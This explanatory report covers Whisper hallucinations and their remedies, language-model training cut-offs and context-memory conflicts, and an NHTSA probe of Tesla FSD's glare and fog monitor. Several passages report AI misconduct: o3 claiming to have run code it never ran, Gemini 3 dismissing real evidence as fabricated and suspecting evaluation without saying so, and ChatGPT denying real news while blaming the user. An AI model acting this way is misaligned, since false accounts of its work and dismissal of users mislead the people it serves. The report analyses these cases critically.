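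The invented phrases are the best evidence for this explanation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 25% of this text and "thanks for watching" 10%. Some outputs credited Amara, a subtitling community, which is hard to explain unless Whisper learned from video subtitles. The particular sound often mattered little, since most of the invented text changed when the team cut or extended the same recordings to different lengths.

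Misaligned captions may have taught Whisper to fill silence, but this is less certain because outsiders can't search the training data. Two experiments make it plausible. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, which many of the transcripts included, and a little more training on transcripts without names stopped this. Borodin and colleagues retrained the end marker on mixtures with between 10% and 90% non-speech clips, and the model stopped more readily when the mixture contained more non-speech. Patterns in the transcripts and the share of non-speech examples can both change what Whisper writes, but neither experiment shows what happened in the original training.

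### Invented text in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of the problem. The study used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The data included 13,140 segments from 437 speakers, with an average length of 10 seconds.

The team ran the segments through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for transcripts that differed between runs and had more words than the speaker said, and checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs, as a stock phrase might be.

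Whisper usually transcribed the real words correctly, then added words nobody had said. When one speaker broke off while retelling Cinderella, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Of the transcripts with invented text, the team judged 38% to be harmful. Some 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% included made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated an authority such as a YouTuber or newsreader.

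Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses trigger the invented text. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for people without it. But within the aphasia group, the share was only slightly higher in segments with invented text (42.4%) than in the rest (40.6%). In the team's statistical model, an increase from 15% to 41% would raise the odds of invented text by only about 28%, so pauses seem to be a modest part of the cause.

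A follow-up by the same team, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), supports this finding. It confirmed 56 cases of text invented by Whisper, 53 of them in recordings of speakers with aphasia. Small edits to the audio, such as adding seconds of silence, produced more cases. After the team accounted for pauses and noise, the odds of invented text were still about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia. Unclear words and unfinished sentences may also make the decoder rely on its prior.

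OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments and only 12 still produced invented text. The follow-up appeared in 2026 but uses transcripts from October 2023, before that retest.

### Newer recognisers and medical notes

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through five rival companies' services, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, which favoured the rivals. Later tests contradict their conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports invented text for 25.2% of noise-only clips with Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and 29.3% with FunASR. In Borodin and colleagues' tests, the rate was 79% for Canary-1B and 91% for OWSM, neither of which is based on Whisper.

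A strong prior alone does not seem to make a speech recogniser invent words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, five of which have a strong prior because their decoder is a full language model. With parts of the recordings blanked out, Whisper added 38 times as many words as the language-model decoders, mostly in loops of repeated text. The exceptions were the two Granite models, which compress the sound most heavily before it reaches the decoder and were also prone to loops. The amount of detail that reaches the decoder may therefore matter more than the strength of its prior, although the models also differed in training.

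The same study found that Whisper large-v3 added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken by people with Indian accents, compared with about one for people with US accents. All five newer models added fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the Indian-accented recordings.

Invented text is more serious in medical notes. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, had processed more than 7 million doctor visits. Healthcare Brew (2024) warns that invented text could misrepresent patients whose speech is irregular. None of these sources gives an error rate for real medical notes, but even a low rate per segment could affect many visits. If one ten-second segment in 100 contained invented text, and errors were independent, about 60% of 15-minute visits would have at least one error. At one segment in 1,000, about 9% would. Doctors can correct a draft, but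 a false detail about treatment is harder to spot than an invented line thanking viewers. In one AphasiaBank interview, Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

### Retraining a few attention heads

The decoder uses components called self-attention heads to draw on the tokens it has already written. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether some of these heads cause more invented text than others. They used 8,732 short clips of city noise and counted any output as an error. Large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and for more than half it wrote only "so".

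The team switched off the 20 numbered heads one at a time. The failure rate fell when eight of them were off and rose for the other 12. Switching off the three worst together cut the rate to 24.1%. The team then switched them back on and retrained only these three, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts. The table also gives the word error rate on audiobooks, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken.

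| Version of Whisper | Noise clips with any output | Word error, clear audiobooks | Word error, harder audiobooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder on blank transcripts destroyed its ability to transcribe speech, but retraining only three heads reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. *AURA* (2026) reports an even lower failure rate, 2.1%, from a reproduction of the method, in which word error on clear audiobooks rose from 1.91% to 2.10%.

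Wang and colleagues' claim that the three heads account for over 75% of the inventions makes the cause sound more localised than it is. The decoder has 32 layers, and the team retrained the heads with those three numbers in every layer, 96 of the 640 in total. They also chose the heads using the same noise clips they reported results on. Borodin and colleagues suppressed invention in Whisper's small version by retraining a random set of parameters, so the three heads may just be a convenient place to make the change rather than the cause of the inventions.

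### What retraining deletes

Audiobooks are an easy test of whether suppressing invented words also loses real speech, because the readers speak clearly and close to a microphone. Borodin and colleagues tested harder speech after retraining only the small version's end marker. On new recordings, the share of non-speech clips with invented words fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the retrained model also returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of accented ones and 42.7% of those with loud background noise.

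To weigh the two kinds of error, the team used

cost = invented words per minute of non-speech + κ × deleted words per minute of speech

where κ reflects how harmful a deleted word is compared with an invented one, and how much of the audio is speech.

| Version of Whisper small | Invented words | Deleted words | Cost if κ = 1 | Cost if κ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32.5 | 1.6 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
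| End marker's score raised by a constant | 10.1 | 17.6 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| End marker retrained | 4.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 70.4 |

Raising the end marker's score is best at κ = 1, but the original is best at κ = 2. κ is likely to be high where most of the audio is speech, as in a doctor's consultation.

Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio. The model wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered just 41% of short phrases that someone really said, compared with 68% for the model it was based on. Zolkepli then added 22,845 synthetic recordings of Whisper's stock phrases, such as "thanks for watching", so that the training data included these phrases as real speech as well as silence with a blank transcript. This reduced invented text on real recordings without speech in 31 of 33 paired comparisons and improved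 phrase recovery in 32.

The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of phrases, up from 70% for the original large-v3. It still wrote words for 48% of the real recordings without speech. It was somewhat worse at ordinary transcription. Word error on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and average character error over 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40.

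### A detector in front of the recogniser

The other remedy leaves Whisper unchanged and puts a voice activity detector in front of it, a small separate model that passes on only the stretches of sound it judges to contain speech. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with noise before or after it. Whisper alone had a word error rate of 105%, which is possible because added words count as errors. A detector called Silero cut this to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the transcript instead gave 17.1%, and using both methods gave 6.5%. The phrase list has to omit "thank you", Whisper's most common hallucination, because people often say it.

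Detectors also classify some noise as speech. Wang and colleagues report that a version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in another noise collection, so a detector that does well in one setting may not do well in another.

How much speech a detector wrongly rejects depends on its threshold. Borodin and colleagues set several detectors to reject at most 10% of speech clips. One of them, FireRedVAD, reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 96.2% to 1.3%. Whisper's own no-speech score, used alone, reduced it to 4.3%, so the model already contains a fairly good detector. The team chose these thresholds on the same clips it used to report results, so results on new audio would probably be worse.

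In a recording with 900 segments that contain speech and 100 that don't, FireRedVAD would, at those rates, prevent about 95 inventions and might discard up to 90 segments of speech. It would probably discard quiet, breathy or slurred speech more often, since that is harder to distinguish from noise, but the team didn't measure detector losses for different kinds of speaker. A better recogniser can't recover the discarded words because it never receives the sound. The detector also can't prevent invention in a segment it rightly passes on, such as one that ends in an unfinished sentence.

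Retraining at least lets the recogniser use the whole recording, including the words around a faint one, but the tests on accented and noisy speech show that a retrained recogniser can also miss a lot of speech. With either method, the transcript doesn't show that a sentence was deleted. Software could instead mark the time of each doubtful segment as "possible speech, not transcribed", so someone can listen to it.

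## Language models cut off from the present

A language model's training data ends on a date called the training cut-off. People may use the model for years afterwards, but it gets no newer information about the world unless a user, a developer or a search tool supplies it. The cut-off is a form of training-time narrowness whose effects get worse as the model ages, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a shop sells bananas for 20 cents each until the cut-off and raises the price to 25 cents three months later. A model that learned the old price will answer "20 cents" with the same confidence before and after the change.

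A model's knowledge also thins out before the cut-off, because people keep writing about an event for years, and little has yet been written about the last few weeks. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each year appeared in phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with a cut-off of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

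### How a model infers the year

The same team tested which year a model treats as the present when nobody states the date. In one test, the model continued a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If it gives "was" and "were" more probability than "is", "are" and "will", it is treating 1960 as past. The model's implied current year was the first year for which the past forms were no longer more probable. Across 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, the implied year differed from the cut-off by an average of 0.85 years.

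In the other test, the team asked for the year directly, in ten phrasings. The answers from a small base version of OLMo 2 averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model's answer was 2023 every time. When the team added 200 to every year in those conversations, the resulting model's answer was 2223. The year a chatbot gives therefore depends heavily on the years in its example conversations.

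A model's exact training cut-off is not enough to determine the current year. Suppose a model's data ends in December 2023 and people use it evenly from July 2024 to the end of 2025. Guessing 2023, the last year in the data, would always be wrong. A third of the questions arrive in 2024 and two-thirds in 2025, so the best single guess is 2025, even though the training data contains no documents from that year.

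Developers can keep a model from having to guess the date by stating it in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. One team tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250.

| Model | Stated the year it was given | Used verb tenses that fit that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned with dated prompts | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
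| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A model can therefore repeat the date correctly while its wording still fits the years around its cut-off. Editing its weights could shift either the year it stated or the tenses it used, but the team found no method that reliably shifted both.

The tense results are less alarming than they look, because some prompts gave implausible years, such as 1912 or 2223. OLMo 2's tenses fitted 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but fitted 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. A date a few years after the cut-off may therefore have more effect than the averages suggest. The test also measures only word choice, so a model that uses the wrong tenses might still give the right answers.

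### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into a stronger form of the problem with Gemini 3 just before Google released it on 18 November 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model rejected his statement that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it said they were AI-generated and pointed to small details in the pictures as proof. Karpathy then realised that he had left the Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

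The model had some reason to distrust the articles, since all of them came from the person it suspected. Suppose that it gave a 10% chance to the year being 2025 and 90% to a prank. An honest user would show it articles from 2025, and a prankster would show it forged ones. If both are equally likely to do so, Bayes' rule leaves the chance at 10%, however many articles arrive. Search results are better evidence because the user doesn't control them. If a prankster could fake them only 1% of the time, then

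P(2025 | search results) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

The starting figure of 10% is harder to defend, because people routinely use models a year or more after their cut-off. The signs of forgery that the model reported in the pictures are also harder to defend. Karpathy had taken the pictures from an ordinary image search, so these signs probably came from the model's expectations. If so, presenting them as visible in the pictures was confabulation.

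A single conversation can't show how often this happens. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, which might have contained an old date.

Other users had similar trouble even when the date was right. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes an AI newsletter, describes asking the model to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, but a summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated both the date and her news as fiction. Its reply contained the edits she wanted and no hint of this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported the same pattern with search turned on. The model's reasoning described real news results as simulated, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

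Search therefore helps only if the model treats the results as real. It may fail to do so because nearly every text set in 2026 in its training data was a forecast or fiction, and it learned to classify such texts that way. Blair suspects instead that Google trained the model too heavily on tests, so that it responds as if it were in one, but both explanations could be true.

### When memory and supplied text disagree

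Researchers call a clash like Karpathy's a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from a conflict between two supplied documents and from inconsistency within a model's own memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, describes a simple test in which the researcher first asks a question alone to get the remembered answer, then asks it again with a text that contradicts that answer. In the shop example, a model that remembers 20 cents would receive a new price list with a price of 25. Its second answer can follow memory, the text or neither.

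In tests like this, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single contradicting text in 94% to 100% of cases, with little difference between low and high levels of certainty. The text has to be coherent, though. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, while passages in which researchers had only swapped one name for another could seem implausible.

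Supplied text can also override what a model has learned when it shouldn't. In another experiment described there, six models first answered questions correctly from memory, then received the same questions after an unrelated passage. In more than 60% of cases, they no longer gave the answer they had learned. A search that returns irrelevant pages could therefore keep a model from giving a correct answer it would have given without the search.

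Facts that change are a partial exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to follow a supplied text when the fact in question changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the model's response better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem because a recent document is most likely to be right about prices, office-holders and other things that change.

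Researchers have tried to find the parts of a network that settle these conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a 2023 study that found some attention heads promote remembered answers and others promote the supplied text. A 2025 study found that these heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model reliably prefer one source.

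### Code that never ran

A chatbot can be wrong about its tools as well as the date. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside the chat and copied the result into its answer.

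The robot planners that proposed squeezing an object were wrong about what they could measure, but they hadn't yet reported a measurement. By contrast, o3 reported the result of a calculation that never took place, which is confabulation even if the number happens to be right.

Transluce suggested several possible causes, including training that rewards correct final answers without penalising a false account of how the model got them. Another possible cause is that o3 did not receive its own reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had found a number, it had access only to the visible conversation, so its account had to come largely from the prior, and many people who write about such calculations do run code. Transluce did not establish how much each cause contributed, but developers can check claims of tool use without knowing the cause, because the software that runs a model's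 tools can record every use.

### Why a guess can pay

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to link made-up birthdays to birthdays that appear only once. If 20% of the items in a random sample appear exactly once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next item will be new, and a model can only guess a birthday it has never seen.

An earlier paper from OpenAI, published in September 2025 with Kalai as lead author, gives the exact guarantee. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

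error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. The theorem also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Facts from after the cut-off break that assumption, and the model has seen them zero times rather than once.

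Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess made with 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

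and abstaining is better. The table gives the average score for other cases.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight right. Without a penalty, the second model wins by 68 to 60. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it scores −28 and the first model still scores 60.

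OpenAI proposes stating the penalty and the matching confidence threshold in each question, because a model otherwise has no information about how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

This argument shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how many of today's errors result from it. There is some evidence that later training matters, since GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Rewards can also discourage guessing, as they probably did when OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit that images were missing.

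### Can a model detect its own ignorance?

Abstention works only if something in the model separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer can't make this distinction, because it must output a token at every step and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than whether a statement is true. On their view, better grading could train a model to produce the words "I don't know" but not to detect when they apply.

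The first point proves little, because a model that has to write something can write "I don't know" instead of stating a fact.

The evidence is against the second point. OpenAI cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as showing that a model's internal activity contains signals that predict whether its answers are accurate. Stated confidence can contain such a signal too. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for open conjectures were far too high but still helped to rank the problems. Probes have also found internal signs of silence in Whisper and, less reliably, of a missing image in vision-language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these signals are only statistics about familiar patterns, but such statistics are still useful for abstention if they differ, on average, between right and wrong answers.

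Their objection is stronger for facts that have gone out of date. If the training data gave the price of a banana as 20 cents thousands of times, a signal based on familiarity will indicate high confidence long after the price has changed. To detect the problem, the model needs to know today's date and that prices tend to change. It can learn from training text that prices change, because older documents give different prices. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* looks for traces of such contradictions by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much their meanings differ.

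Ackermann and Emanuilov's remedy is an external program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. But a database can also go out of date, and blocking every unsupported claim will block true ones that the database lacks.

### How often models abstain

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures abstention separately from accuracy. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, up from a previous best of 39%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. Per 100 questions, that is about 53 right answers, 41 wrong ones and six abstentions. On the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5.1 High gave a wrong answer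 51% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 48% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 26%.

The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Gemini 3 Pro led with +13. A hypothetical model with 30 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 52 abstentions would score almost the same, at +12. If each error subtracted three points instead, Gemini 3 Pro would score about −70 and the hypothetical model −24. A model that declined every question would beat both. A user who can easily check an answer might still prefer Gemini 3 Pro.

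Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. In tests from the middle of 2026, models were poorly calibrated on the open conjectures, but the leading models were well calibrated on AI-generated portraits. Neither task involves facts that changed after the cut-off, for which a model's confidence is likely to be least informative.

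### What search changes

Search gives a model access to recent events, but only if the model uses it. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's model did not. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web So Why Don't They*, *Wired* described the wrong answers as expected, given the models' training cut-offs.

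The cut-off explains why ChatGPT had no record of the raid, but it doesn't justify the denial. Its training data ended too early to include a report, whether or not the raid happened, so the lack of one was no evidence either way. ChatGPT should have searched or said that its information ended earlier. Instead, it attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation, much as Gemini 3 had dismissed Karpathy's articles as forgeries.

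Two products built on models from the same company can also differ. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes converting a website to another format with Gemini in a coding tool. Gemini offered to add links as references, but the links didn't work. When the user asked Gemini's ordinary web app, it supplied good, current ones. The post doesn't establish whether search explains the difference.

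A search can also return pages that lack the answer or contradict each other. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions with supplied text, ten for each of five situations. When the text was on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o mini answered anyway in three of ten cases. When two sources disagreed, it chose one source's answer every time.

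Telling GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all these errors, but each model then declined one of the ten questions it could have answered.

Hintsanen also tried an external check that doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions. It combines three scores between 0 and 1: how well repeated answers agree (A), how little the answer changes when someone rephrases the question (P), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text (C). The check blocks an answer if

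1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The check blocked none of the answerable questions, but it missed seven of the ten conflicts between sources with both GPT-4o models. The model chose one side and repeated it consistently in the source's own words, so all three scores were high enough to pass. With the instruction and the check together, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o made none of these errors, but each still declined the one answerable question.

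OpenAI notes that search also leaves the incentive to guess in place. If a search finds nothing useful, a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards a guess over "I don't know".

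## Cars that drive by camera in glare and fog

A car at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres in the second after its cameras lose a usable view of the road, so it can't simply decline to respond, as a chatbot without current information can. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) detects such a loss and warns the driver in time. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

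### From cameras and radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. Tesla removed the radar in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). A software update also switched off the radar in older cars. FSD now relies entirely on cameras to find vehicles, pedestrians and the road.

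When Tesla began this move, it also developed a "degradation detection" system, meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and alert the driver. The system monitors the input channel, presumably using the camera images themselves, since FSD has no other view of the road ahead.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear for itself. Wipers can clear ordinary rain and headlights can deal with darkness, which leaves mainly glare, fog and airborne dust.

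### What NHTSA has reported

The only death among the crashes in the investigation happened in Arizona in November 2023. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier accident, where sun glare was impairing drivers' vision. A Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed her, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, citing four crashes. Tesla has since settled with Story's family on undisclosed terms.

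On 18 March 2026 the agency replaced that evaluation with a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

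Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording is somewhat ambiguous, but read literally, the statement about vehicles ahead applies only to the additional crashes, not all nine. That reading fits the Arizona crash, which killed a pedestrian.

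Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, and the other six would apparently have happened in the same way. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently. The agency plans to examine six more recent incidents.

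The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, which has the same title, gives 2,410,002. Both figures count all the cars with FSD in the models under investigation, not only those that failed. The new total, which is a third higher, includes model years up to 2026 instead of 2024.

These concerns are under investigation, and NHTSA has not found a defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The July letter contained 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including the request for details of each crash. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, treats the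 investigation as under way. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or a closure.

The nine crashes are evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and fog, but they can't show how often it fails. If it warned a driver in fog and the driver took over safely, there was no crash to report, so the sample leaves out its successes. To estimate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how far people drive with FSD in such conditions. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals don't separate foggy miles from clear ones.

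### How early a warning has to come

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 29 metres per second (about 105 km/h), the driver takes two seconds to respond to an alert, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. It covers 58 metres before braking starts and another 60 while braking, or 118 in all. The alert therefore has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

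If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, an alert triggered by the obstacle comes too late. To stop within 60 metres, the same driver would already have to be travelling at about 65 km/h or less. The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog, before any obstacle is in view. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages.

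An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. The reason may have been false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. If the cameras are impaired in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, a monitor that detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alert in 2% of the others will give 95 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Only about one alert in 22 would be genuine, and drivers would soon learn to ignore even a loud one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more real fog.

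Handing control to the driver works best if the driver can still see when the cameras can't, but low sun may blind both at once. Drivers are also most likely to wear sunglasses in glare, so the camera that monitors them can fail at the same time. According to Digital Trends' description of Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

Tesla's advertising may also affect how ready drivers are to take over. Tesla claimed in a post on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked whether this and 14 other public statements imply more capability than the system has.

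### A monitor has to learn too

The July letter names two versions of the monitoring software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA has asked how large their training sets were, how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how many of their classifications were wrong. These requests imply that the monitor is a learned system, so its training data can be narrow. A monitor trained on thick white fog but little backlit dust might classify a dusty view as normal. Similarly, a vision-language model that Ahmed and colleagues trained on black images learned to reject black images but still accepted wrong images. Robot warning signals that detect only unfamiliar images have the same weakness, because a partly obscured road can look like a familiar empty one.

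Another approach is to improve the camera input. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said a breakthrough it called "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. This could help, because ordinary image processing can flatten faint differences within a bright patch, and by the data processing inequality no later step can recover them from the picture alone. But if the sun has pushed a group of pixels to their maximum reading, the raw data doesn't contain those differences either. Tesla's claim was about glare, not fog, where much of the loss occurs before the light reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

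Tesla has also changed the cameras on some older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

### What fog does to each sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that low visibility has little effect on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The physics supports this for radar, but less so for lidar in fog.

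Meteorologists can define visibility, V, as the distance over which fog removes 95% of a beam of light. The share that remains after a distance d is then

e^(−3d/V)

When fog limits visibility to 100 metres, 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera without being scattered or absorbed. From 100 metres away, 5% does. A lidar pulse has to travel there and back, so at a similar wavelength the shares for those distances are 5% and 0.25%. Fog can therefore be a serious problem for both sensors, but these figures don't show which one performs better, because a lidar supplies its own light and can use timing to separate a car's echo from the fog's.

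Car radar usually has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Sun glare doesn't interfere with it either. An ordinary radar measures the distance and speed of objects well but their horizontal and vertical position only roughly, so it can confuse a metal sign above the road with a stopped car.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would be more useful than general physics for judging this system.

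### Can an extra sensor make things worse?

Sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by arguing that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also said that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

In principle, extra information can't hurt. If W is the state of the road, C the camera input and R the radar input, then

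I(W; C, R) = I(W; C) + I(W; R | C)

and the last term, which is what radar adds once the camera input is known, is never negative. But this is a limit on what the best possible software could do. Real software can use a noisy sensor badly.

Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the next car with a typical error of 2 metres in clear air and 20 metres in fog, while a radar's typical error is 5 metres in both. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/error². The table compares this average with other methods.

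| Method | Typical error in clear air | Typical error in fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 2.0 m | 20 m |
| Radar alone | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Plain average | 2.7 m | 10.3 m |
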